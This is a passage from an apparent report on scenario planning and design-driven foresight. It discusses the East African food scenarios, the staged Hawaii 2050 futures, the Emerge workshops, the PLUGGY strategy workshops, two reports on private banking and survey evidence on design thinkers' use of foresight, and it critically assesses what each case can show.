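Vervoort had already worked on scenarios to which the idea could apply. *The future of food security, environments and livelihoods in Eastern Africa* (Vervoort, Palazzo and colleagues, 2013) describes four versions of 2030 developed in four workshops in 2010 and 2011. About 120 people took part in making or using them, including government advisers, farmers' organisations, exporters, charities and journalists. The participants combined two uncertainties to build the scenarios: whether the region's countries would integrate, and whether governments, companies and civil society would act ahead of problems or only react to them.

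| | Act ahead of problems | React to problems |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated region | *Industrious Ants* | *Herd of Zebra* |
| Fragmented region | *Lone Leopards* | *Sleeping Lions* |

This was conventional planning, and it predated the worldmaking paper, which proposes questions to make worldmaking usable in workshops. Goodman's five operations also suggest questions, each of which brings out a choice in the East African scenarios.

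- *What counts as one thing?* The project concentrated on Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and added Rwanda and Burundi when it came to the modelling. Its region is a group of states. A family that herds cattle in two of them would draw it differently.
- *What gets the emphasis?* Future rainfall in the region is highly uncertain, but the project did not make it an axis because it wanted to study social and economic change. A farmer without irrigation might well have put rain first.
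- *What comes first?* All four stories begin with governance and go on to infrastructure, livelihoods, agriculture, food security and finally the environment. In that order, the land is where the effects of government end up. A story that started from the soil would suggest different causes.
- *What is missing, and what did somebody fill in?* The population figures leave out migration. *Sleeping Lions* includes a severe drought from 2020 to 2022 in which many people die of hunger and disease, but the figures do not allow for anyone to leave.
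- *What has been bent?* The name *Sleeping Lions* suggests idle governments. In the story, some of them make deals with foreign investors that benefit the elite, so somebody was awake.

The project team had reasons for several of these choices, and none of them is a mistake. Any other set of scenarios would also have required choices. The questions would let participants see the choices and make different ones.

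In a worldmaking workshop, the herder and the official would each build their own version of the present before anyone discussed 2030. The official might start from a fragmented region that has yet to integrate, while the herder might start from one that people and cattle have always crossed, where borders get in the way. They would then read *Herd of Zebra*, in which better roads and railways attract foreign companies. The official would see countries being joined together, but the herder might see a railway across a grazing route.

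Under discordant pluralism, the facilitator would keep both versions of the present and use the clash between them to question a plan, rather than seek agreement on a phrase such as "balance trade and herding". Planners of regional transport would then have to work out where cattle can cross the line and who can open a closed border in a drought, questions the official alone might never have asked. This invented example shows what Vervoort and colleagues mean by making the contrasts and tensions between worlds "productive". They also think that "embodied" worldmaking strengthens people's imagination, an idea close to the staged futures of the next section.

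### Who tells the story

Once a group has made a world, someone has to describe it to others, which means choosing again what to include and emphasise. Raven and Elahi point out that every narrative has a narrator, whose account is incomplete and takes a side.

Tense also affects how readers respond to a scenario. The East African stories look back from 2030 on the previous twenty years. Raven and Elahi quote the critic John Clute's remark that the past tense implies a teller who survives the tale. Readers of *Sleeping Lions* are therefore quietly reassured that somebody is still there after the drought to write the report. The past tense can be useful for making a disaster seem real but survivable, as in *The Collapse of Western Civilisation* (2014), where Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe an ecological disaster from the viewpoint of a Chinese academic institution a few hundred years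 later. The present tense leaves the outcome open. Readers tend to distrust the future tense because they know it from prophets, politicians and advertisements.

Point of view matters as much. The sentence about deaths in the drought comes from a narrator who can see the whole region but not anyone's feelings. A woman who describes selling her last goats would win more sympathy, but she couldn't tell the reader what the ministers had agreed. A narrator who follows one character closely can report that character's thoughts, which may make a grain trader easier to understand or much less likeable. Raven and Elahi do not think sympathy is always an advantage. A more detached account will influence readers less, which helps if planners want to hear readers' own opinions of a future.

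Raven and Elahi also sort stories by whether a new technology dominates a thinly drawn world or the world determines what the technology can do, and by whether the story relies on spectacle or on the relations between characters. They suggest that a spectacular story about a gadget tends to insist and seduce, while a drama set in a coherent world tends to persuade through empathy.

People can mistake a speculative image for something real when they see it without its explanation. The design studio Superflux made images of disaster handbooks and of the ARK Radio, an imaginary device for communicating after a catastrophe. Members of the public asked to buy the radio or to join their local chapter of the foundation behind it, which was also fictional.

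Genre also affects what readers expect of a story about the future. *Facing the Strategic Sublime* (2022), published in the science fiction magazine *Vector*, suggests that the scenario's closest literary relative may be the Gothic tale, since both give shape to forces that already trouble people. Reading *Sleeping Lions* as a Gothic tale rather than as science fiction shifts its subject from 2030 to the deals that governments are making now.

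### What keeps a made world in order

Planners usually require scenarios to be plausible, and it seems a scenario can be plausible only if it starts from a fixed present. If participants may rebuild the present as well as the future, it is hard to see what would make any world unacceptable.

Goodman calls his position a "radical relativism under rigorous restraints". He thinks people count a statement as true when it conflicts with neither the beliefs they cannot give up, such as the laws of logic and recent observations, nor the principles of the version it belongs to. He adds that "a willingness to welcome all worlds builds none". In a later essay, *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984), Goodman again grants that not all versions are right.

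These restraints work well on the present, because a participant who describes a present without droughts can be corrected from the rainfall records. They work less well on 2030, which nobody in 2010 had observed. A story about 2030 only has to be consistent with itself and with firmly held beliefs about how things change. This is close to Herman Kahn's test of plausibility and has the same weakness, which is that those beliefs may be wrong. Shell's managers firmly believed in cheap oil, and Pierre Wack's whole purpose was to shake that belief. Goodman knew that such beliefs can give way, as "the earth is at rest" did when it went from dogma to a choice of reference frame.

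Some writers want stricter limits on what scenarios can include. Hopster, writing about how to study future changes in people's values, wants scenarios to keep to "real possibilities", meaning what could come about from a particular point in history. This range is much narrower than what logic or physics permits. *Mapping Possibilities*, a talk on scenarios for the future of science, recommends basing each scenario on a philosophical theory of how science changes. The theory "regulates imagination", and rival theories lead to rival scenarios that people can compare.

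In Vector's *Adventures in Science Fiction Prototyping* (2023), an interviewee who uses science fiction to explore the future of the oceans wants to take apart "the cult of plausibility". The interviewee argues that more data and better models will remove some of the uncertainty about the oceans, but never all of it, and that much of what is happening there already takes people by surprise.

Hopster's rule is safer for a planner who has to defend a scenario to a board. But "a particular point in history" assumes that everyone agrees on what the present is like, and worldmaking is strongest on this question. A 2030 in which borders hardly matter may look fanciful to ministry officials and ordinary to herders. Planners can still use the plausibility test if they apply it separately to each group's view of the present. This means asking whether the scenario's future could develop from that present,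 and asking the group which of its beliefs it would refuse to give up.

### Testing a decision across made worlds

The East African scenarios show what a planner needs to test a decision. At a workshop in Nairobi, people from outside government described the East Africa they wanted in 2030. Working backwards from that goal, they produced a strategy for the world of *Lone Leopards*, and the project set out how the strategy would have to change in the other three worlds. Two economic models estimated calorie supply, trade in maize and milk, and land use in every scenario, so that people could compare the scenarios.

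That comparison works because a calorie means the same in all four worlds. For a herder, cattle may also be savings, a dowry and a reason for neighbours to help, all of which a table of calories leaves out. The more deeply the worlds differ, the less a planner can learn about them from a common measure. The number of worlds is also a problem, since three presents with four futures each make twelve, and Wack thought six had been far too many for Shell's managers.

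One compromise is to build the rival presents early and use them to choose the uncertainties, correct omissions and add questions for the stress test. The planners could then test the decision against the usual small set of scenarios. This gives up some of the pluralism, because somebody has to decide which parts of the herder's present get into the final four scenarios. Gregory would at least want that person to make the reasons public.

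Vervoort and colleagues call their paper exploratory. They discuss the potential and expected limitations of worldmaking and suggest experiments, so their claim that it leads to more imaginative scenarios was still a prediction when they published it in 2015. In a related method, Mehnert (2021) uses speculative worldbuilding to help people examine the images of the future they already have, arguing that such images guide decisions while leaving most of the surrounding world unstated. This supports the diagnosis by Vervoort and colleagues but does not test their proposal. A fair test would give two groups the same plan, have only one group build rival versions of the present first, and count the weaknesses each group finds.

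## Experiential scenarios: futures people can walk into

In August 2006, about 530 people visited four versions of Hawaii in 2050, each presented by actors in its own ballroom at a former pineapple cannery in Honolulu. These were experiential scenarios, meaning futures staged as places, events or objects that people experience with their senses. Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan, then graduate students at the University of Hawaii, designed them. The fullest account is Candy's doctoral dissertation, *The Futures of Everyday Life* (2010), so it comes from someone who wanted the event to succeed.

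The state legislature had asked the university's futures research centre to help with "Hawaii 2050", a public consultation on making the islands sustainable. The state had run a similar exercise, "Hawaii 2000", in 1970 and 1971. Hundreds of thousands of people took part, but its plans fell apart in the 1973 oil crisis, which also made Shell's planners famous.

### From four texts to four rooms

Jim Dator, the centre's director, sorts images of the future into four types: society keeps growing, collapses, disciplines itself around shared values, or transforms into something hardly recognisable. Dator, Candy and Dunagan wrote one scenario of each type. Dator's types are fixed in advance, unlike the axes of a two-by-two matrix. A group using them has to consider collapse even if nobody would have chosen to, but it may miss an uncertainty peculiar to the place.

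Normally the team would have handed out the texts for discussion, but Candy had found that written scenarios excite some readers and seem dry or irrelevant to others. He first thought of showing objects from each future along diverging timelines, like a small museum. The team switched to performances, in which every visitor had a part, because a story would be easier to follow and because hundreds of people had to move through the rooms on a tight schedule.

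- *Orange* (growth): visitors sat in an underwater casino and listened to two candidates for governor, both of them corporations. One sold nuclear power and desalinated water, and the other ran a virtual world with over a billion users. The visitors, as members of an electoral college, asked questions and stated their preference.
- *Silver* (collapse): guards in aloha-print combat fatigues ushered visitors into rows. The world economy had failed after oil production peaked, and the remains of the US military ran the islands behind a puppet monarchy. The visitors were refugees from drowned Pacific atolls and had to swear allegiance.
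- *Maroon* (discipline): visitors sat on artificial grass for the first session of a compulsory course. They filled in a questionnaire on their farming knowledge and learned about hemp clothing and fuel from algae.
- *Blue* (transformation): visitors were unmodified humans whose unhappiness was lowering the world average. Cheerful clinic staff offered them gills, wings, or green skin that feeds its owner on sunlight, except in cloudy weather.

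The team tried not to make any future obviously the best or worst. Hawaiian residents had usually liked the disciplined, green future most, so *Maroon*, the team's version of it, had compulsory classes and no chairs.

Each visitor spent about half an hour in one room, discussed it in a small group and then saw a second room. One man found the cynical use of Hawaiian culture in *Silver* so disturbing that he interrupted the scene to argue. Candy was delighted and remembers the discussions as unusually energetic.

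### What the survey measured

The Hawaii Institute for Public Affairs collected 287 questionnaires at the end of the event, from a little over half of those present. The respondents rated four statements:

| Statement, shortened | Strongly agreed | Agreed strongly or somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| I learned useful information about Hawaii's future | 53.0% | 94.0% |
| The presentations and speakers gave new information and perspectives | 55.0% | 94.0% |
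| Experiencing alternative futures was thought-provoking and motivates me to act | 60.1% | 94.2% |
| I was able to express my opinions | 51.0% | 92.6% |

Ten years later, Candy (2016) quoted the 94% in a blog post, *Ghosts of futures past*, as a sign that the rooms had affected people's thinking and their desire to act. But the ordinary speakers also got 94%. The rooms did better only in the share of people who agreed strongly, by five percentage points, and the statements differ too much for a close comparison. Candy himself had complained in 2010 that the statement about the rooms mixes two questions, since something can provoke thought without moving anyone to act. An exit survey also cannot show whether people who felt motivated went on to act.

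In *Immersive futures for "Hawaii 2050"* (2006), a blog post written before the event, Candy described a planned series of community discussions about possible, probable and preferable futures that would lead to a sustainability plan. When the discussions took place, the legislature dropped the stage in which people considered alternative futures. Participants went straight to defining "sustainability" and ranking topics such as water and housing. The plan appeared in 2008 without having been tested against different futures, which is the purpose for which planners build scenarios. Candy calls the political results "underwhelming", for reasons that he thinks went well beyond the designers' immersive rooms.

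### From a general future to an object

Candy and Dunagan later explained their way of working as a ladder with four rungs. The designer starts with a setting, which is a general type of future, and chooses a scenario, a particular story of that type. The designer then chooses a situation, the moment in the story that the audience will enter. The bottom rung is "stuff", the things people can see and handle. The table shows the four rungs for *Maroon* and for the hospital's *Kitchen Table* world.

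| Rung | *Maroon* | *Kitchen Table* |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Discipline | Collapse, at least of a public service |
| Scenario | Hawaii averts an economic crisis and goes back to governing itself by valley and watershed | Nurses leave, data leaks destroy trust, and families take over most of the care |
| Situation | The first session of a compulsory class in 2050 | A morning in 2040 when Doreen's neighbour is away and the visitor has to look in on her |
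| Stuff | Artificial grass, a questionnaire | An ordinary scale, a card on the fridge with a number to ring |

*The Experiential Futures Ladder*, a short summary of the method, stresses that a designer should not make an isolated object from a random future. The cereal box from the Oxford Forum was such an object. Visitors use the ladder in reverse, working out the world from the things in front of them. Candy compares this to watching a film, in which a small set suggests a whole city.

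Going down the ladder can also expose gaps in the scenario. The hospital's staff thought that a card with a phone number might still work in *Kitchen Table*. Anyone staging the scene has to decide who answers the phone, and in a country short of nurses the caller may wait a long time. Campos Moller (2021) argues that futurists too seldom use design to discover such problems, and that many use it only to deliver a scenario they have already built. On Candy's account, design in the Hawaiian rooms mostly served to deliver the scenarios, since the three futurists had written them before the designers and actors started work.

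### Emerge and the people who vanished

Candy and Dunagan devised the ladder in March 2012 at Emerge, an event at Arizona State University. Its organisers included Cynthia Selin, who later co-convened the Oxford Forum. Selin (2015), in *Merging art and design in foresight*, calls the event's products "mediated scenarios", meaning scenarios and design fictions developed or presented through art, design and information technology. Nine workshops of artists, engineers, scientists and designers made films, games, printed objects and performances in about a day and a half. The topics included healthcare robots and the convenience store of the future. Julian Bleecker and Nick Foster of the Near Future Laboratory led a group that made a design fiction video. Most of this resembled design fiction more than planning, because the groups made single provocations and had no set of worlds to compare.

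Candy and Dunagan's workshop went furthest from planning, because its twenty participants invented a past. Modern Phoenix stands on the ruins of the Hohokam, a society that dug huge irrigation canals and disappeared about a century before Europeans arrived. *The People Who Vanished* (2016) describes how the group picked out a pattern in a map of the canals and presented it as a symbol. They doctored photographs to show the same symbol among the remains of the Indus Valley, Nazca and Easter Island civilisations, all of which had collapsed. When the audience left the auditorium, an enormous copy of the symbol lay on a nearby mountainside.

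The group wanted people in Phoenix to ask whether they might be the next to vanish. That is a good question, and the canals are real, but the evidence that made the question frightening was false. Anyone who believed the story would have had to unlearn it before thinking seriously about the city's water. The audience also saw only one implied future, with no alternative in which Phoenix copes.

Kelliher and Byrne (2015), in *Design futures in action*, call the project a "simulated hoax". They turned it into an interactive book for a museum exhibition on Emerge. Visitors could examine the doctored material as if it were real or listen to Candy and Dunagan explain how they had made it.

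Kelliher and Byrne's team collected 1,498 workshop videos and over 2,000 photographs from Emerge. For *Studying Emerge* (2015), Davies, Selin and colleagues used a team of eleven to observe how the workshops' techniques worked in practice. The exhibition drew more than 20,000 visitors in three months, who left over 250 letters to the future and 537 recorded messages. These records show that many people were willing to take part, but they give little evidence of whether anyone understood the future better. Kelliher and Byrne themselves repeat a warning by the futurist Noah Raford that such work can be "visually rich, but analytically impoverished".

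### Starting from other people's futures

In Honolulu, people walked through a 2050 imagined by three futurists. The designer Kelly Kornet started instead with futures that people already had in mind. She had grown up near Chemical Valley in Ontario, which has about 40% of Canada's petrochemical industry. For the project described in *Causing An Effect* (Kornet, 2015), she interviewed environmental activists from polluted places about the futures they hoped for, feared and expected. She then made objects from those futures, such as signs of an industrial accident or of better-enforced pollution laws, and exhibited them in Toronto.

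By 2019 Candy and Kornet had turned this into a general method called ethnographic experiential futures. "Ethnographic" refers to the anthropologist's practice of learning how a group sees its world, and the interviews follow a technique that the anthropologist Robert Textor developed in the 1970s. The method has five steps:

1. *Map* the images of the future that people hold, usually by interviewing them.
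2. *Multiply* these by adding futures that nobody mentioned. Kornet left this step out because she wanted to present the activists' own views.
3. *Mediate*, which means turning the futures into objects, images or scenes.
4. *Mount* the result where people will come across it.
5. *Map* again, by recording how people respond.

The second step can matter because people will not be surprised by a future they already expect. An earlier project in Honolulu's Chinatown is an example. Candy, Dunagan and their collaborators talked to residents, who were anxious about gentrification but seldom said so in public. The team put up signs announcing the arrival of Starbucks and luxury flats. It also staged futures that went beyond the residents' worries, including a flu epidemic and a world in which China is the leading power.

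The method gives people outside the project more say over which futures get staged, which partly addresses the concern behind worldmaking. Designers still choose which of an interviewee's fears to turn into a sign or a prop, and a fear looks much more definite as an object with a Starbucks logo. The second mapping could also measure changes in people's thinking if the team asked the same people the same questions before and after. The projects behind the method were less systematic. In one, strangers recorded their dreams of the future by telephone, and participants in a Los Angeles workshop made objects from the recordings and mailed them to the callers. The organisers learned what recipients thought only if they wrote about it on social media.

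### Why staging might work

In *The Experiential Turn*, Candy and Dunagan (2016) argue that futurists have had little influence on the public largely because of an "experiential gulf" between abstract accounts of the future and life as people feel it. Candy draws psychological support partly from construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in more abstract terms than near ones. Someone invited to a conference in Barcelona next year wonders whether it would help their career, but a week before it they wonder who will look after the dog. People can even be more confident about the distant future than the near one, because abstract ideas leave out the details that cause trouble. An experiential scenario, such as a room set in 2050, restores those details.

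Candy's other argument is about memory. Candy's slides for the 2018 talk *Felt Futures* quote psychologists who found that people can later draw on imagined scenarios as a substitute for real experience. A legislator who has sworn allegiance to a puppet king might then recall the ceremony when voting on emergency powers.

This argument is reasonable, but most of the research behind it concerns personal choices and nearby events, and Candy applies it to whole societies decades ahead. Hawaii 2050 is a partial counterexample. The rooms seem to have bridged the gulf for hundreds of people, including state senators, but the legislature still went back to ordinary planning.

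Few studies have directly examined the effects of experiential scenarios. Stulberg, in *Excavating Our Futures*, observed that the experience at the centre of the method had "yet to be studied with rigour", and interviewed people who had taken part in scenarios staged by students in Toronto. Such interviews can record what participants thought and felt, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether a written scenario would have worked as well.

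Researchers have measured more in related kinds of work, with mixed results. At a natural history museum in England, upper secondary students took part in activities on climate change that combined scenarios and the arts with scientific discussion. Results published in 2024 showed significant rises in their futures literacy (roughly, their ability to use ideas about the future), their sense that they could act on environmental problems and their positive emotions, but not in their interest in learning science outside school. In Finland, farmers and others in agriculture completed a psychological questionnaire before and after attending two futures workshops, and their awareness of the future showed no statistically significant change. Neither project isolated the effect of staging, so these results don't show whether the Hawaiian rooms had an effect.

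### The trouble with vividness

The details that make a staged future memorable also make its visitors prone to the conjunction fallacy, which Paul Schoemaker studied in business students. In an earlier experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Candy cites, people judged a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

Each rung of the ladder adds details of this kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one in ten chance that people will have radically altered their bodies by 2050 and, if they have, a one in fifty chance that a world government will pay for the gills. The chance of *Blue* is then one in five hundred. Visitors should remember the one in ten chance of altered bodies, but the clinic is much easier to remember.

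Candy reports that people in futures workshops often begin by doubting the future they have to work on and end up passionately attached to it. He proposes that organisers use staging to supplement reasoned judgements of likelihood, not replace them, and that they stage several futures that contradict one another, so that no single one dominates.

The second safeguard is stronger because it builds the comparison into the event. But Candy admits that staging several futures in parallel is rare, and even in Honolulu each visitor saw only two of the four rooms. The futurist Jamais Cascio went from *Blue* to *Silver*, so he saw the clinic and the soldiers but missed the election and the class. Candy suggests that the order of the rooms may also affect what people conclude. If so, the organisers influence the result through the timetable as well as the script.

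Candy recommends designing experiential scenarios backwards from the impression one wants to make. To illustrate that experience can be designed, he cites Alfred Hitchcock's remark that an audience is like a giant organ for the director to play. Candy's stated aim was gentler, to show people their own assumptions. But a consultant who wants a board to fear a competitor could use the same techniques, and a frightened board member is in a poor position to ask what other scenarios the consultant could have staged. Readers of a written scenario can at least reread the paragraph that alarmed them.

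FoAM (2018), a network of artists and researchers who build walk-in stories about the future, warns that these can be intense and disorienting. It recommends a social space where visitors can recover and compare impressions. The small-group discussions in Honolulu partly served this purpose.

Staging also takes a lot of time and labour. The four rooms required a year of meetings and weeks of long days, with two theatre troupes, graphic designers and many volunteers, on what Candy calls a shoestring budget. People who have spent a summer searching for props such as aloha-print camouflage will be slower to decide that the scenario was wrong than people who wrote a one-page story. The hospital could start with something smaller, using a borrowed flat, a bathroom scale, a card on the fridge and a colleague told not to answer the telephone.

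## Design methods in strategy work

In most of the experiential scenarios described above, designers gave form to a future that somebody had already written. Some organisations involve designers earlier, while still deciding what to do. Researchers call this design-driven foresight, the joint use of design and foresight methods to inform strategy.

Bühring and Liedtka (2018), in *Embracing systematic futures thinking*, argue that corporate planners, foresight specialists and designers have similar aims but different starting points. Corporate planners usually start from constraints, such as the company's money and skills. Foresight specialists start from what might happen outside the company, and designers start from what they would make if anything were possible. Each starting point has its own risk. People who start from constraints tend to stay close to the present. Too much attention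 to uncertainty can leave managers feeling powerless, as Shell's first scenarios did. Designers who ignore constraints come up with ideas that nobody can carry out.

Bühring and Liedtka's best example is a software company whose core skills might become obsolete. Its team built prototypes that showed the threat at several levels, from an executive's dashboard to the inbox of a salesperson answering a customer's question about price. Employees could see what the threat meant for their own jobs. Bühring and Liedtka do not name the company or report what it did next, and they admit that researchers know little about how designers and other specialists work together on the longer-term future.

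### The PLUGGY workshops

One example is PLUGGY, a project funded by the European Commission from 2016 to 2019. Four research centres, three companies, a museum and a cultural foundation developed software that the public could use to make their own digital exhibitions of cultural heritage. Users made exhibitions about silk wedding dresses from the Peloponnese, industrial chimneys in Málaga and old Slovak coins.

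The contract also required the partners to plan how they would use the results afterwards. They had few comparable products to learn from, and most museums prefer to keep control of what they exhibit. The partners also disagreed. Universities and cultural organisations wanted open-source software, while some of the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. Company staff found the project "too theoretical and abstract", and the academics thought the companies' contribution was not thorough enough.

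One of the three companies, an interaction design agency, coordinated the plan and ran six workshops. Simeone and D'Ippolito followed the process from the inside and described it in *The potential of design-driven foresight to support strategy articulation through experiential learning* (2022).

The first workshop took place in Italy in 2017 and lasted four hours. The agency opened it with a design fiction story in which holograms changed around a museum object, to show participants that their ideas did not have to be realistic yet. The participants, few of them designers, then described future uses of the software and the business models behind them. They made paper mock-ups of the applications with coloured markers, scissors and glue. The groups did not have to choose between ideas, so each could produce several. Afterwards the partners wrote a short joint document on which results were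 most worth exploiting. The document helped the programmers, who had money for only a limited number of functions.

The Commission's project officer then asked for a more realistic plan. The agency held five more workshops in different places, with local curators and other outsiders. This time mixed teams of programmers and non-programmers worked with pieces of code, parts of screens and more advanced prototypes. To think about software licences, the terms on which other people may use and change the code, each team made up a picture story about how people might use its prototype under a particular licence. The teams recommended very different licences, from strict open-source terms to tight control of all intellectual property. Between workshops the agency revised the written plan and sent it round for comment.

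### How the partners learned

Simeone and D'Ippolito collected 30 mock-ups, images and prototypes, along with observation notes and the project's official documents. They also held two focus groups and nine interviews. From these they identified three ways in which the workshops helped people learn.

The first is translation. To make a story together, a lawyer or programmer had to turn their knowledge into an example the rest of the team could use. One researcher said she finally had a better understanding of how a software licence works.

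The workshops also gave people a safe place to experiment. Because the mock-ups were rough and set in the future, there were no wrong answers, and people felt able to talk about subjects outside their expertise. A company executive liked finding out what the other companies were thinking "without having to expose myself too much". Simeone and D'Ippolito acknowledge that the partners were also competing to steer the project towards their own interests.

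Finally, the objects made conversations more specific because people could see exactly what they disagreed about. One participant would point at a paper screen and ask whether a function belonged in the main menu, and another would answer by drawing a button somewhere else.

The partners ended up with a set of separate software components, which outsiders could use alone or combine. The licences favoured openness but let outside commercial developers keep some control. Each partner also wrote its own plan. One considered offering the technology to museums as a service. Another had no programmers but realised it could install and configure the software for clients. Two partners found their plans were complementary and formed a partnership.

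Some participants found the open-endedness disorienting. A manager at one of the companies complained that "these events change the cards on the table", because it was hard to keep track of how the software's functions changed between workshops.

### What one case can show

The partners called their ideas "exploitation scenarios", and Simeone and D'Ippolito describe the foresight part of the method as scenario planning. In this report's terms the ideas were mostly strategies, because the partners could choose the licence and the business model themselves. Simeone and D'Ippolito do not report that the partners tested these choices against alternative contexts. An obvious uncertainty was whether museums would let the public curate. A plan to sell services to museums might do well if museums opened up their collections and fail if they guarded them more closely.

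PLUGGY is useful mainly for inventing strategies worth testing, a stage that planning manuals neglect. The workshops gave nine organisations more options than they started with, including some that suited partners with opposed interests.

As a single case, PLUGGY can show in detail how people learned about licences by making up stories, but not whether the partners would have done worse without craft materials. Nine organisations that meet repeatedly for more than two years, with a coordinator who revises the plan after each meeting, would probably come to understand each other anyway. Participants did say that they learned differently in the workshops than from ordinary conversations or from reading one another's emails and reports, but that is a weak comparison.

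Simeone was on the agency's five-person team, so he was studying work he had helped to do. He told the partners about the research, and D'Ippolito analysed the data independently and challenged his interpretations. However, part of their evidence comes from the official plans, in which the partners praised the workshops, and the partners wrote those plans for the project's funder, with the agency coordinating. The study covers what the partners intended to do with the software, but not whether it later found users or customers.

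Simeone and D'Ippolito think their findings extend to larger organisations, where departments disagree as the partners did. But nobody in PLUGGY could impose a licence on the others, so the partners had to find a solution that most of them could accept. A company whose chief executive can decide may have less need for such workshops, or may ignore their results.

### Two reports on private banking

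In *Foresight and Design*, Buehring (spelled Bühring above) and Bishop (2020) compare a conventional report with one that combines foresight and design. The conventional report is a 2014 discussion paper on private banking in Asia by the consultancy Ernst & Young. The other is a 2016 study of private banking in 2030 that Buehring carried out at a design school with support from an unnamed financial institution.

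| | Ernst & Young, 2014 | Design school, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| How far it looks | The next few years | 2020 and 2030 |
| Basis | Market conditions and industry trends | Several rounds of questions to experts inside and outside finance, plus wider social and environmental trends |
| Form | Short text with bullet points and statistical graphs | Stories about bank staff and clients, comic-style drawings and a visual map of the findings, alongside text |
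| Picture of the future | One | Eleven scenarios from several points of view |
| Typical advice | Go digital and operate more efficiently and at larger scale | Become the client's point of contact for a network of specialist partners |

An executive could read the Ernst & Young paper quickly, while the drawings and the map might reach people who would never open a consultant's report.

Buehring and Bishop also claim that the Ernst & Young paper could only improve the existing banking system and did not challenge it. Their own quotations do not fully support this. Ernst & Young made a single forecast, but it was that all private banks would undergo major transformation within a few years, with the top banks going digital and the middle ones merging.

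The design school's eleven scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests. They are compatible with one another and came from the experts' agreement about futures they would prefer, presented at two dates and from several points of view. In one passage, financial deregulation drives the market in 2030 and the Chinese currency moves closer to becoming the world's main reserve currency. A bank would also need to know how its plan would do if governments tightened the rules and the currency's role stayed the same, but the scenarios don't cover that case.

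Buehring and Bishop hope that visual material will make readers feel "This is a real future!" But a drawing of a banker in 2030, like any detailed story, makes deregulation easier to imagine without making it more likely.

The two reports also differed in date, time horizon and readership, among other things, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of design. Buehring and Bishop assume that Ernst & Young would have reached much the same conclusions in a report paid for by a bank as it did in the free one. They did not test whether the two reports led bankers to different decisions. The earlier article with Liedtka adds little independent evidence, because three of its four examples come from the same banking study.

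Their distinction between two kinds of change is more useful. Foresight deals with "inbound" change, which comes from the world, and design deals with "outbound" change, which an organisation makes itself. They suggest that the right mix of foresight and design depends on how much freedom the organisation has. The hospital in the first section cannot change the law on prescriptions, so it should spend more of its effort on foresight than a software company that can launch a product next month should.

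### Designing for tomorrow's users

Designers can also learn from foresight. Many companies use design thinking, a method of innovation based on how designers work. In the version taught at Stanford University, a team observes users, defines their problem, generates ideas, builds prototypes and tests them. The team learns mostly about people's present lives, although people will use the product in the future.

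Writers on innovation call this the "faster horses" problem, after a remark, probably wrongly attributed to Henry Ford, that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses. A good designer would have noticed that these people needed to travel faster. Observation would have been less help in predicting the need for chauffeurs. Gottlieb Daimler, one of the inventors of the car, reportedly expected world demand never to exceed a million cars because there would not be enough chauffeurs. Watching early motorists would have supported his forecast, but cars later became easier to drive and most owners no longer needed a chauffeur.

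Schwarz, Wach and Rohrbeck (2023), in *How to anchor design thinking in the future*, refer to a combined process, published in 2019, that keeps the steps of design thinking and adds foresight to them:

- While the team observes users, it also looks for changes in technology, law and society that users may not know about. It questions its own assumptions too, since people tend to notice evidence that agrees with them.
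- While it defines the problem, it asks which trends are likely to last, what could stop them, and who has the power to bring about a different future.
- Before it settles on a solution, it writes several planning scenarios of the surroundings in which the product will have to work. The team can use them to test an existing idea or to come up with new ones.

The last two steps, prototyping and testing, change little because foresight specialists had already borrowed them from designers. These specialists run small trials of a new product or service before a company commits to it.

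For the hospital, the process would probably have uncovered the forgotten rule about who may change a dose before anyone designed the monitoring centre, but it would also have taken longer. The 2019 proposal did not include a trial of the combined process, so it has no data on how much time the additions take or how often they change a design.

### What design thinkers say they use

Schwarz and colleagues wanted to know whether design teams were already using foresight methods. In 2018 they contacted 1,352 people they had found by searching LinkedIn for "design thinking", and 302 replied. Of the respondents, about three in ten had at least ten years' experience of design thinking projects, nearly half were in Europe, and 27% worked in organisations with fewer than ten people.

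Respondents rated how far they used each of five approaches to the future, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| Approach | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Expert interviews | 5.29 |
| Trend research | 4.98 |
| Intuition, experience or knowledge of the future | 4.87 |
| Structured scenario planning | 4.62 |
| Science fiction novels and films | 3.28 |

Schwarz and colleagues found more use of foresight than they had expected, and the result for scenario planning surprised them most. They had expected more use of science fiction because it is popular among technology entrepreneurs.

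They also found two groups of approaches that the same people tended to use together. One is scenario planning, trend research and science fiction, which they think widen the range of options a team considers. The other is expert interviews and intuition, which draw on what particular people know.

Respondents then rated how much each approach had contributed to the success of their projects. They rated expert interviews highest and scenario planning second, and said science fiction had contributed little. For every approach, people who used it more also rated its contribution higher.

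That last result does not show that foresight makes projects succeed. People who think a method is useless tend to stop using it, so heavy users would rate it highly even if it made no difference. Schwarz and colleagues did not compare projects that used scenarios with projects that did not, and they had no outside measure of success, such as sales or whether the product was launched. The article's abstract gives the sample as 302 projects, but it was 302 people, who answered about their projects in general.

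The word "scenario" is also ambiguous. The questionnaire did not explain the phrase "structured scenario planning approach", and the respondents were design thinkers. Many of them probably write design scenarios, so some may have had in mind a story about a customer rather than a set of alternative worlds. This could explain part of the surprising result.

Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one person's account in each case and that people on LinkedIn may not be typical. They did not ask when in a project people used each method, and they cannot recommend one method over another. According to Schwarz's website, *Corporate Foresight*, another article by Schwarz and Wach, on novels and films in design thinking, also uses a survey of 302 design thinkers. The two articles probably draw on the same answers, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

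### Studies that measure outcomes

Evidence of results was also scarce for foresight in general. In 2023 the World Economic Forum noted that researchers had done surprisingly little to test the benefits of foresight for organisations and their decision-makers. One benefit it listed came from a before-and-after study of close to 90 managers and executives at an American technology company. Their decision-making style became more intuitive, though whether that is an improvement depends on how good their intuition is.

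A quasi-experiment, which compares groups without fully random assignment, came closer to testing scenarios in design. Engineers from a manufacturing company and university students weighed the environmental benefits of a new technology against its financial ones, some with scenarios and some without. Scenarios improved six of the seven good decision-making practices assessed by a standard questionnaire, though the effect was small. The participants analysed a single trade-off, so the result is weak evidence about strategies that take years to work out. The questionnaire also measured how people made decisions, not how those decisions turned out.

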